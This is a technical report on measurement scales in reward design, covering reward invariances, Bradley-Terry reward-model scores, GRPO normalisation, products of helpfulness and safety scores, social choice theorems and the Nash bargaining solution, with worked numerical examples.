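When a task can end, the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step after it ends. Adding a constant to the rewards before the end, but not to the zeros after it, changes how attractive finishing is. The zero of the reward therefore has a meaning in such a task, because a step with reward 0 is exactly as good as a step after the task has ended.

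We can repair the shift with potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, let the potential be −10 in every ordinary state and 0 in the final states. A move between two ordinary states then adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which is the constant we wanted. The move that ends the task adds 10, which makes up for the later rewards of 1 that the agent misses by stopping.

Constant shifts are a special case of potential shaping only in discounted tasks that never end. In tasks with final states, the potential must be 0 at the end, and in undiscounted tasks, a constant potential adds nothing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists constant shifts as a special case for every discount factor, which is too broad.

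### Changes that depend on the task

Shaping is safe in every environment with the same discount factor. Other changes are safe only for particular transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the agent gets 4 in one and 0 in the other. The expected reward is 2, and it would still be 2 if the rewards were 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S*′-redistribution, where *S*′ is the successor state, because it moves reward between an action's possible successor states without changing the expected reward.

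Redistribution becomes dangerous if someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. If the probabilities in the example change to 0.9 and 0.1, the three versions have expected rewards of 3.6, 2 and 8.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, we can choose any expected rewards for the new environment, and some redistribution will produce exactly those without changing the expected rewards in the old one. A simulator with slightly wrong physics could create such a difference. The result doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, because then there is nothing to redistribute across successor states.

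The largest class of changes keeps only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call its members optimality-preserving transformations. We may choose any new function Ψ for the value of each state and then any new rewards *R*₂ for which

E[*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *S*′) + γΨ(*S*′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. In a single choice among three answers with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, we could change the rewards to 10, 0 and 9. The best answer is still best, but the other two have swapped places. A developer who cares only about optimal behaviour is therefore using less information than an ordinal scale provides.

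### What does each use tolerate?

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution, in any combination. This is the right equivalence to require when training may not reach the optimum. The table compares this result with those of Skalse and colleagues for other uses.

| What must stay the same | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Any optimality-preserving change |
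|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal policies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The order of all policies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The behaviour of a noisy agent | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Preferences among lotteries over trajectories | Allowed | Allowed if all starting states have the same potential | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The noisy agent in the third row makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. A standard model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−*L*/*T*), where *L* is the return the agent loses by taking the action and the temperature *T* controls how noisy the agent is. If one of two actions loses 1 and *T* is 1, the agent picks the better action about 73% of the time (odds of *e* to 1). Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88%. The unit of the reward therefore matters, but only relative to the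 temperature. Doubling both leaves the behaviour unchanged, so someone who sees the behaviour but doesn't know *T* can't recover the unit.

People don't follow this model exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people discount the future differently from the standard formula and are often sensitive to risk. The invariances describe what we could learn if the model were true.

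The last row connects rewards to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If someone ranks lotteries over whole trajectories by expected return, the return is their utility function, measured on an interval scale. Skalse and colleagues show that a positive affine change of the return corresponds to scaling the rewards and shaping them with a potential that has the same value at all starting states. Redistribution isn't allowed, because it can change the return of a single trajectory, and a lottery can put all its probability on that trajectory.

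### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

People who help train an AI system often say which of two examples of behaviour is better, but they rarely state returns or choose among lotteries. We can learn more from these comparisons if people sometimes make mistakes.

If three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3, someone who compares them without error reveals only their order, which would be the same if the returns were 0, 2 and 3. As with utilities, the order alone doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking. An even chance of the best and the worst is better than the middle trajectory in the first case but worse in the second. If the person instead errs more often when two returns are closer together, and confuses the middle trajectory with the worst more often than with the best, the middle return must be nearer to the worst.

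Whether errors in preference comparisons reveal the size of differences in return depends on how the errors arise. Researchers usually assume that the odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal the exponential of the difference between their returns, which may first be multiplied by a constant. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error would not reveal differences in this way, and that their results assume unlimited data.

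What is fixed also depends on which comparisons people make. If they can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including a single step with an empty fragment, their choices fix even the zero of the reward. A step has a reward of 0 if they are equally likely to choose it or the empty fragment, though annotators probably could not make this comparison reliably. If they compare only complete trajectories, one constant remains undetermined, the potential shared by all the starting states.

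### The scores of a reward model

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score that a chatbot's reward model gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, and developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the same assumption about errors. It gives the probability of preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ as

*P*(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

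Training the reward model means making the probability of the annotators' actual choices, the likelihood, as high as possible. Suppose we replace *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) + *C*(*x*), where *C* is any function of the prompt. The difference becomes

[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *C*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *C*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

Every probability is the same as before, and so is the likelihood. The data therefore can't determine *C*(*x*), as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave only a single constant undetermined, but here each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, because nobody compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another.

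Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question scores of 2 and 0, and two answers to a legal question scores of 5 and 4. Scores of 12 and 10 for cooking and −1 and −2 for law would fit the training comparisons equally well. We can meaningfully say that the gap between the cooking answers is twice the gap between the legal answers, but not that the legal answers are better than the cooking answers, or that any of the four is good. A trained network still outputs particular numbers, but the comparisons give us no reason to trust their level.

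This causes trouble for anyone who wants to accept only answers above some score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this problem with Bradley-Terry scores and adds data in which answers are also labeled good, normal or bad. Its reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, and training pushes the distribution into the part of the scale that matches the label. Adding the labels changed average scores on four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the model's size. However, such benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model picks the better answer, which it can do without getting the level of its scores right.

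### What does a gap of 1 mean?

The unit of a Bradley-Terry score is fixed. A gap of 1 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer with odds of *e* to 1, or about 73% of the time. If we doubled all the scores, the model would predict 88% for the same pair of answers, which would not fit the data. Because the unit is fixed and the zero is arbitrary, *r* lies on a difference scale for each prompt.

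For each prompt *x*, the learned reward *r*(*x*, *y*) lies on a difference scale, so its exponential lies on a ratio scale. Adding *C*(*x*) to every score for that prompt multiplies every exp(*r*) by the same positive number, exp(*C*(*x*)), and leaves their ratios unchanged. The ratio exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁))/exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂)) is the odds of preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂. If we call exp(*r*) an answer's strength, scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to strengths of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The first answer is about 2.72 times as strong as the second, and this remains true if we add 100 to all three scores. The ratio of the first two scores, however, changes from 2 to 1 to 102 to 101.

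Like any representation, this one requires the observed preferences to be consistent with each other. If annotators prefer A to B with odds of 3 to 1 and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, the representation requires them to prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1. If the odds for A and C are really 5 to 1, no set of scores can match all three comparisons, so a fitted model will get at least one wrong.

Even when the model fits, the unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer an answer with its punctuation corrected, and 90% prefer an answer that leaves out a dangerous dose of a medicine. The reward gap is log 9, or about 2.2, in both cases. The unit also depends on who compares the answers. If a careful group of annotators picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and a hurried group picks the same answer 70% of the time, the gap is 2.2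 for the first group and 0.85 for the second, although both groups may care equally. When everyone agrees, no finite gap fits best, because a wider gap always makes the unanimous choice more probable.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which the reference answer is already good. One answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would see little difference between the two, but their Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 2.3, more than the gap between an answer that ties with the reference and one that beats it 90% of the time. They conclude that Bradley-Terry scores don't automatically correspond to utilities. They propose passing the scores through a log-sigmoid function, which this report discusses later, along with turning scores into probabilities.

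### What training reads from the scores

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from the base model they started with. The aim is to make

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

as large as possible, where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two distributions are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

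We can find the best policy exactly. For a given prompt, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we solve this for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens when π equals π\*. So the optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(*r*/β).

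Multiplying a base probability by exp(*r*/β) gives a meaningful result even though a constant *C*(*x*) can be added to every score for a prompt. The base probability lies on an absolute scale and exp(*r*/β) lies on a ratio scale for each prompt, so adding *C*(*x*) multiplies every product by the same factor, which dividing by *Z* removes. Suppose the base model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and B scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the new odds of B against A are 0.25 × e², or about 1.85, whether the scores are 0 and 2 or 50 and 52, so the trained model gives B about 65% of the time.

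The optimum depends on *r* and β only through *r*/β. Raising β to 2 lowers B's probability to about 40%, and then doubling the scores brings it back to 65%. A developer who sees only the trained policy therefore can't tell a large reward with a strong penalty from a small reward with a weak one. This makes it hard to compare two reward models at a single β, since one may do better merely because its scores are more spread out. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training with a range of penalty strengths and comparing the resulting trade-offs.

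Other training methods discard the scale. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, describe a common one called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The developer samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward *Rᵢ*. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer,

*Âᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

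GRPO's advantages don't change if we replace every *Rᵢ* with *aRᵢ* + *b*, where *a* is positive, because subtracting the mean cancels *b* and dividing by the standard deviation cancels *a*. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do rewards of 15, 25, 35 and 65. GRPO thus treats the final reward as lying on an interval scale, with a separate unit and zero for every prompt. Squaring the rewards isn't admissible on such a scale. The original rewards become 1, 4, 9 and 36, with advantages of −0.83, −0.61, −0.25 and 1.69, so training would discourage the third answer, which previously had an advantage of 0.

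This normalisation removes the scale of reward differences, the one thing that the Bradley-Terry model had fixed across prompts. If the rewards of two answers to one prompt differ by 0.1 and those of two answers to another differ by 5, each pair gets advantages of −1 and 1. Rescaling the reward also does not change its balance with the drift penalty, because GRPO, as Huang and colleagues describe it, normalises the reward first and then subtracts the penalty separately. The scale of the reward would matter again in a method that subtracted the penalty from the reward before normalising.

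The invariance applies only to the final reward. If that reward is a product, such as helpfulness times safety, normalising the product does not cancel a constant added to one of the factors.

### Differences do not determine levels

Some methods depend on how high a score is, not only on how it compares with others. One is Focal Reward, from Huang and colleagues' paper. A language model acts as judge and scores answers on several criteria, each from 0 to some maximum, such as 10. Easy criteria, such as fluency, soon get high scores, while harder ones lag behind. The method therefore estimates how close each criterion is to its maximum and moves weight to those with more room for improvement. The estimate, *P*, is the criterion's average score, weighted toward the better answers, divided by the maximum score. The method multiplies the criterion's original weight by roughly (1 − *P*)², then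 rescales all the weights to keep their total the same.

Huang and colleagues prove that score differences between answers can't determine *P*. Suppose we add the same constant to every score on one criterion, and the scores stay within the permitted range. The differences between answers don't change, and neither do the rewards based on them under the original weights, but *P* rises by the constant divided by the maximum score. If the average on a 10-point criterion is 5, *P* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.25. Adding 3 to every score raises *P* to 0.8 and cuts the multiplier to 0.04, so the criterion would lose most of its weight even though no answer had improved relative to another.

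A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore couldn't supply *P*, which has to come from the judge's absolute scores. Those scores depend on how the judge uses the 0-to-10 scale. In experiments with three models and six benchmarks, Focal Reward beat the best method with fixed weights in all 18 cases, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, so the judge's absolute scores were at least good enough to be useful. However, all the methods used the same judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the result would change with a judge that used the scale differently. Huang and colleagues warn that if the judge's absolute scores are poorly calibrated, the weights may inherit the errors.

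## What changes when two scores are multiplied?

If we add *b* to one score and *d* to another before multiplying, we get

(*r*₁ + *b*)(*r*₂ + *d*) = *r*₁*r*₂ + *d* · *r*₁ + *b* · *r*₂ + *bd*.

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The two middle terms form a weighted sum of the scores, which can change the ranking. Whoever chose the zero point of each score also set the weights *d* and *b*, probably without meaning to.

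Suppose answer X scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for safety, and answer Y scores 4 for both. The products are 9 and 16, so Y ranks first. Adding 10 to both helpfulness scores makes them 11 and 14, so the products become 99 and 56, and X ranks first. Safety now counts for more because the ranking depends on the ratios between scores. Y's helpfulness was 4 times X's and is now only about 1.27 times X's, while X's safety is still 2.25 times Y's.

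When two answers have positive scores and each is better on one score, a large enough constant added to the helpfulness scores always puts the safer answer first, and a large enough constant added to the safety scores always puts the more helpful answer first. If one answer is better on both scores, no shift that keeps the scores positive can reverse the order. An arbitrary choice of zero can therefore change the ranking exactly when there is a trade-off, which is when the designer needs the formula to settle the comparison.

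Adding 10 to both scores gives products of 209 for X and 196 for Y. X also has the higher sum of original scores, 10 to 8. As the number added to both scores grows, the original product matters less, and the ranking by product approaches the ranking by sum.

This is harder to control with reward models trained on comparisons, because the zero of their scores is arbitrary for each prompt. The weights *b* and *d* therefore vary from prompt to prompt. Without anyone intending it, helpfulness could dominate the product for a cooking question and safety for a legal question.

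### Negative scores

If we multiply helpfulness and safety scores, an answer that scores −3 on both gets 9 and ranks above an answer that scores 2 on both, which gets 4. If we first add 4 to every score, the products become 1 and 36, and the better answer ranks higher. Without this shift, when the safety score is −3, each extra point of helpfulness lowers the product by 3, so training would push the system to be less helpful.

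With a third score of −3, the product would be −27, so the fault occurs only when an even number of scores are negative. A designer could replace negative scores with 0. But answers scoring (−3, −3) and (−3, 9) would then both have a product of 0, so training would not favor either one.

In physics, it can be correct for two negatives to multiply to a positive. One example in Falmagne and Narens (1983) is Coulomb's law, under which the force between two charges is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. Two negative charges repel each other just as two positive charges do, so the product should be positive in both cases. Zero charge is also a physical fact. But an answer that is both unhelpful and dangerous isn't good, so scores that are multiplied together must never be negative.

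### Sums depend on units, products on zeros

Addition has the opposite weakness. The table compares the sums and products of X and Y after two changes to the helpfulness scores.

| | Original | Helpfulness × 10 | Helpfulness + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of X and Y | (1, 9), (4, 4) | (10, 9), (40, 4) | (11, 9), (14, 4) |
| Sums | 10, 8 | 19, 44 | 20, 18 |
| Products | 9, 16 | 90, 160 | 99, 56 |

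Changing the unit of one score can reverse a ranking based on the sum, and changing its zero can reverse a ranking based on the product. A designer who knows the zeros but can't compare the units therefore has a reason to multiply, while one who can compare the units but not the zeros has a reason to add.

A sum can be uninformative even when its terms share a unit. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) describes an air pollution index from the early 1970s that added up the mass of every pollutant. By that index, carbon monoxide made up over half of all air pollution. Another index first divided each pollutant's mass by the level at which it is known to do harm, and carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%. Multiplying the masses would make these weights irrelevant to comparisons, because they would scale every product by the same factor. But the product would be zero wherever any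 one pollutant was absent, no matter how much there was of the others.

### Which rules survive independent changes of scale?

Mathematicians have worked out which rules for combining scores give the same ranking when each score's scale is changed separately. Many of these results come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences or utilities into a group ranking. The same mathematics applies to other kinds of scores.

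For positive scores on ratio scales, essentially only multiplication works. *Determining merged relative scores* (1990) considers any rule that turns a list of positive scores into one positive number. The rule must be continuous, meaning that small changes in the scores never make the result jump. It must also rank lists in the same order when we multiply each score by its own positive factor. The theorem is that every such rule ranks by a weighted product,

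*r*₁^*c*₁ · *r*₂^*c*₂ · … · *rₙ*^*cₙ*,

for some constants *c*₁ to *cₙ*. The body mass index has this form, with exponents of 1 for weight and −2 for height. The theorem doesn't determine the exponents, so a designer who multiplies still has to choose how much each score matters.

The idea of a proof is easier to see with logarithms, because rescaling a score adds a constant to its logarithm. If we plot each pair of scores by its logarithms, a ranking that rescaling doesn't change must stay the same when we slide every point by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose points P and Q tie, and M is the midpoint between them. Sliding by half the distance from P to Q moves P to M and M to Q. If M ranked above P, Q would therefore rank above M, and so above P, which contradicts the tie. M can't rank below P for the same reason, so all three tie. Repeating this argument, and using continuity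 to fill the gaps, gives a straight line of ties. Sliding that line gives parallel lines of ties. The ranking therefore follows a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is the logarithm of a weighted product.

If scores have a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, we can apply the same argument without taking logarithms, and the result is a weighted sum of the scores. Bradley-Terry scores are of this kind within each prompt, so the safe way to combine two sets is to add them.

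Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied what happens if a rule must also treat all the scores alike and return *x* when every score is *x*. In a 1996 survey, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce summarises their results for comparisons between two merged scores:

| Scales of the scores | Rules that give meaningful comparisons |
|---|---|
| Ratio scales with independent units | Only the geometric mean |
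| Interval scales with the same unit but independent zeros | Only the arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales with independent units and zeros | None |

X and Y show why independent interval scales are so restrictive. Choosing a new unit and zero for helpfulness can turn the values 1 and 4 into any two numbers in the same order, and the same is true of the safety scores. X and Y could therefore become (0, 100) and (1, 99), where X is 1 point less helpful and 1 point safer than Y. They could also become (0, 1) and (100, 0), where X is 100 points less helpful and 1 point safer. If a rule's ranking stays the same under all these changes, the rule must settle every conflict between the two scores in favor of the same score.

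Such conflicts can't all be ties, because (0, 3) would then tie with both (1, 1) and (2, 2), although (2, 2) is better than (1, 1) on both scores. The only rule left is to follow one score and ignore the other, which Aczél and Roberts exclude by requiring equal treatment.

The lecture notes *Meaningfulness and the Possible Psychophysical Laws* include a related result of Luce's, that no law can turn a quantity on an interval scale into one on a ratio scale. Adding a constant to the input would have to multiply the output by a constant, which an exponential function does. But changing the input's unit would also have to multiply the output by a constant, which an exponential function doesn't do. Bradley-Terry scores avoid this problem because their unit is fixed.

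### When scores can be negative

Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied rankings based on several scores that can each be positive, negative or zero. They proved that if a ranking is continuous, satisfies weak Pareto (an option with a higher score on every scale ranks higher), and stays the same when the unit of each score is changed independently, then it must rank options by one score alone. Economists call such a ranking dictatorial. The result also holds for interval scales, because a ranking that stays the same under independent changes of both unit and zero also stays the same under changes of unit alone.

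The ordinary product of two scores is continuous, and its rankings don't change when the units do, so it must violate weak Pareto if scores can be negative. For example, it ranks (−3, −3) above (2, 2) because 9 is greater than 4, even though both scores are lower in the first pair.

In *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof of the theorem. With two scores, the central step is to compare other pairs with (0, 0). Changing the units can turn (1, −1) into any other pair with a positive first score and a negative second score, so all these pairs must compare with (0, 0) in the same way. Weak Pareto rules out a tie. The same argument applies to pairs with a negative first score and a positive second score, starting from (−1, 1).

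Suppose (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both ranked below (0, 0). Then (0, −1) would also rank below (0, 0), because it is worse on both scores than (1, −0.5), which ranks below (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) would also rank below (−δ, 0) for a small enough δ. In the same way, (−δ, 0) would rank below (0, −ε) for a small enough ε. But changing the second score's unit turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so (0, −ε) would also have to rank below (−δ, 0), which is a contradiction.

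A mirror-image argument shows that (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can't both rank above (0, 0). One must rank above it and the other below, so the sign of a single score decides the comparison. The rest of Nebel's proof extends this to comparisons that don't involve (0, 0).

Tsui and Weymark find that weighted products satisfy the conditions again if every score must be positive or zero. However, none satisfies the stronger condition that raising one score without lowering any other is always an improvement. For example, the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of 0. The formula used to train GPT-5 deliberately works this way, so raising the other score doesn't improve the result when the safety score is 0.

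### What do the theorems assume?

The theorems about rankings concern rules that compare two options using only those options' scores. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, a correction to a 1980 paper by the economist Kevin Roberts, restates three conditions that together lead to such a rule. The rule must rank the options for every possible assignment of scores. It must treat two options as tied if they have the same scores. And its ranking of two options must not depend on any other option's scores.

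A formula that measures each score from the worst answer in a batch breaks the last of these conditions, because adding an even worse answer would move the zeros. But changing the unit or zero of either score independently doesn't affect how the products compare, because each factor is a difference between two scores.

Morreau and Weymark (2016) argue in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that the standard framework does not distinguish a change in the measurement scale from a change in well-being. In their example, two people's well-being is (40, 70) under policy *x* and (50, 50) under policy *y*, and society prefers *x* because its sum is larger. Everyone's well-being then falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), and society prefers *y* because it now gives priority to the worst off. If the unit of measurement is then halved, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). A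 rule that depends only on the numbers must prefer *x* again, even though changing the unit made no one better off.

Morreau and Weymark therefore make the scale part of the rule's input. Changing only the scale must still leave the ranking the same, but a real change in well-being may alter it. This allows many more rules than the standard framework does.

Luce later made a similar distinction about his own work. In 1959, he argued from scale types alone that people who match the intensity of a light to that of a sound must do so according to a power function. This seemed to make experiments on the question unnecessary, and after criticism he largely conceded that his interpretation was wrong. His 1990 version relies on an assumption about the stimuli that experiments could disprove. It assumes, roughly, that multiplying the intensity of every sound by the same factor changes the intensities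 of all the matching lights by some common factor.

A designer can use the objection to defend a product on a named scale. If the designer adds 10 to every helpfulness score, so that *h*′ = *h* + 10, and also changes the formula from *hs* to (*h*′ − 10)*s*, the ranking stays the same. But the designer still needs a reason from outside the theorems for starting with *hs* rather than (*h* + 10)*s*.

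### Multiplying averages

A policy produces many different answers, and training tries to raise their average reward. The average of a product can differ from the product of the averages:

E[*r*₁*r*₂] = E[*r*₁] · E[*r*₂] + Cov(*r*₁, *r*₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two scores tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Suppose half of a policy's answers score (4, 0) and the other half score (0, 4). Every answer has a product of 0, so the average product is 0. Each score averages 2, so the product of the averages is 4. The average product is lower by 4 because the two scores have a covariance of −4. A second policy, which always scores (1, 1), gets 1 on both measures, so it ranks above the first policy by average product but below it by product of averages.

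If each user gets one answer and needs it to be both helpful and safe, the average product is the better measure, because the mixed policy never gives such an answer. If the scores are benefits to two groups that will both use the system many times, the product of averages may be better. Training on the product of each answer's scores is meant to raise the average product, which generally differs from the system's average helpfulness multiplied by its average safety.

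The choice of an arbitrary zero matters here too. If we add 1 to every score, the mixed policy's answers score (5, 1) and (1, 5), so its average product is 5. The other policy always scores (2, 2), so its average product is 4. The mixed policy now scores higher on both measures. The covariance is still −4, but the averages have changed.

The order of operations also matters over time. If an agent gets rewards of (4, 0) at one step and (0, 4) at the next, multiplying at each step and then adding gives 0, while adding up each reward first and then multiplying gives 16. Sums don't have this problem, since we can add and average rewards in any order.

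### Shaping the factors

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged when we apply it to the whole reward, but it can change them when we apply it to the factors of a product. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the shaping terms, each step's reward becomes

(*r*₁ + *F*₁)(*r*₂ + *F*₂) = *r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*F*₁ + *r*₁*F*₂ + *F*₁*F*₂.

By itself, *F*₁ cancels over time, but *r*₂*F*₁ may not, because the potential gained on entering a state and the potential lost on leaving it may be multiplied by different values of *r*₂.

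Suppose an agent can go back and forth between states A and B in a task without discounting. The reward *r*₁ is always 0 on these moves, while *r*₂ is 2 on the way to B and 1 on the way back, so the product is 0 at every step. If we then shape only *r*₁, with a potential of 0 at A and 3 at B, its values become 3 and −3, and the products become 3 × 2 = 6 and −3 × 1 = −3. The agent now earns 3 per round trip. If finishing the task gives a single reward of 10, the agent earns more from four round trips, which give 12. The products would have cancelled if *r*₂ had been the same in both directions.

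Shaping both factors with the same potential makes the problem worse, because their product then includes the term *F*₁*F*₂. This term is 3 × 3 = 9 on the way to B and (−3) × (−3) = 9 on the way back, so it alone adds 18 per round trip.

A designer can avoid the problem by multiplying the rewards first and then shaping the product. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell then applies. If the designer instead wants to multiply two returns, the shaping terms do cancel within each return, except for the potential of the starting state. The result is

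(*G*₁ − Φ₁(*s*₀))(*G*₂ − Φ₂(*s*₀)),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the original returns. Shaping has moved the zero of each factor, so the product again includes an unplanned weighted sum.

### Counting the reversals

A developer can check how much the choice of scale matters for a particular set of answers by applying the admissible changes to one factor at a time (or to both, for a change in a shared unit), as in the definition used by Roberts and colleagues. After each change, the developer ranks the answers again and counts how many pairs of answers have switched order.

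For example, five answers with scores of (1, 9), (4, 4), (2, 7), (9, 2) and (6, 6) form ten pairs. The table shows how many of them reverse.

| Change | Reversed when ranking by product | Reversed when ranking by sum |
|---|---|---|
| First score × 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second score × 10 | 0 | 5 |
| First score + 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Second score + 10 | 1 | 0 |

If both scores lie on ratio scales, the only admissible changes are multiplying each score by a positive constant, and these never change the ranking by product. If the zeros are arbitrary, we can also add constants to the scores, which can change the ranking. The order of (6, 6) and (4, 4) never changes, because (6, 6) is better on both scores. Each of the other nine pairs changes order if we add the right constants. For instance, (2, 7) overtakes (6, 6) if we add more than 22 to both first scores.

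When the scores come from reward models trained on comparisons, the developer should count only pairs of answers to the same prompt and try separate shifts for each prompt.

Finding no reversals in a sample doesn't prove that a product is safe, since a larger shift might still cause one. For positive scores, we can calculate how large the shift must be. Suppose answer Q has a higher product than answer P, but P has a higher second score. Adding *b* to the first score reverses their order when

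*b* > (Q's product − P's product) / (P's second score − Q's second score).

For X and Y, the limit is (16 − 9)/(9 − 4) = 1.4. The developer can compare this limit with the uncertainty about where zero belongs. On scales from 0 to 1, like those used for GPT-5, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 0.5 has a product of 0.30, while an answer with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a safety of 0.9 has a product of 0.27. The limit here is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, so the order would reverse if the zero of helpfulness belonged 0.1 lower on the scale.

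## Which assumptions justify a product of utilities?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not fix the zero of a utility function, and a ranking by product can depend on where the zeros are. Anyone who multiplies utilities therefore needs a further assumption. One option is to measure every utility from a particular outcome, such as what happens if negotiations fail. Another is to check whether a product of utilities can represent a person's preferences among gambles, in which case those preferences determine the zeros.

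### Gains over a disagreement outcome

The best-known product of utilities comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two people who could both benefit from cooperating but have to agree on how. Nash gives the disagreement outcome, which is what happens if they don't cooperate, a utility of 0 for both people. We can still multiply either person's utilities by a positive number, but we can no longer add a constant to them, so they lie on a ratio scale.

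Suppose disagreement gives the two people utilities of (2, 1), agreement X gives them (3, 10) and agreement Y gives them (6, 5). The table shows what happens if we replace the first person's utility *u*₁ with 3*u*₁ + 7.

| | Original | With 3*u*₁ + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (2, 1) | (13, 1) |
| X and Y | (3, 10), (6, 5) | (16, 10), (25, 5) |
| Gains from X and Y | (1, 9), (4, 4) | (3, 9), (12, 4) |
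| Products of gains | 9, 16 | 27, 48 |
| Products of utilities | 30, 30 | 160, 125 |

X and Y have equal products of utilities before the 7 is added, and X has the larger product afterward. Y's product of gains stays larger than X's, because subtracting the utility of disagreement cancels the added 7.

This shows that the product of gains is a meaningful quantity to compare, but not that the two people should maximise it. For that, Nash relies on four conditions. The solution must be efficient, meaning that no other available agreement is better for both people. It must also be symmetric, so if swapping the two people's gains leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged, both must gain the same amount. Nash interprets this as equal bargaining skill. The solution must not depend on the units of the utilities. Finally, it must stay the same if other agreements become unavailable, a condition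 economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash proves that the only solution satisfying all four conditions is the agreement with the largest product of gains among those where nobody loses. The proof starts from that agreement and chooses the units so that each person gains 1 from it. No available agreement can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree on a lottery with a small chance of it and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected gains would be greater than 1. We can therefore draw a symmetric square around all the available agreements, with (1, 1) in the middle of one side. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the agreements that aren't available doesn't remove (1, 1), so it remains the solution.

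The proof assumes that people can agree on lotteries. In the example, a lottery that gives Y with probability *p* and X otherwise has expected gains of 1 + 3*p* and 9 − 5*p*. Their product is largest when *p* is 11/15, where the gains are 3.2 and about 5.33 and the product is about 17.07. If lotteries are available, Nash's solution is therefore this lottery and not Y. The theorem also identifies only the best option, so it doesn't justify using products of gains to rank a whole list of outcomes.

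Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything but the box for everything but Jack's hat, which gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 10, the product is still largest for this trade. But the sum of their gains is then largest when Bill hands over all his goods and gets at most the pen in return, which leaves him worse off than if he had not traded.

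### Is the product the only reasonable solution?

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) show that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Like Nash's solution, it doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the utility scales.

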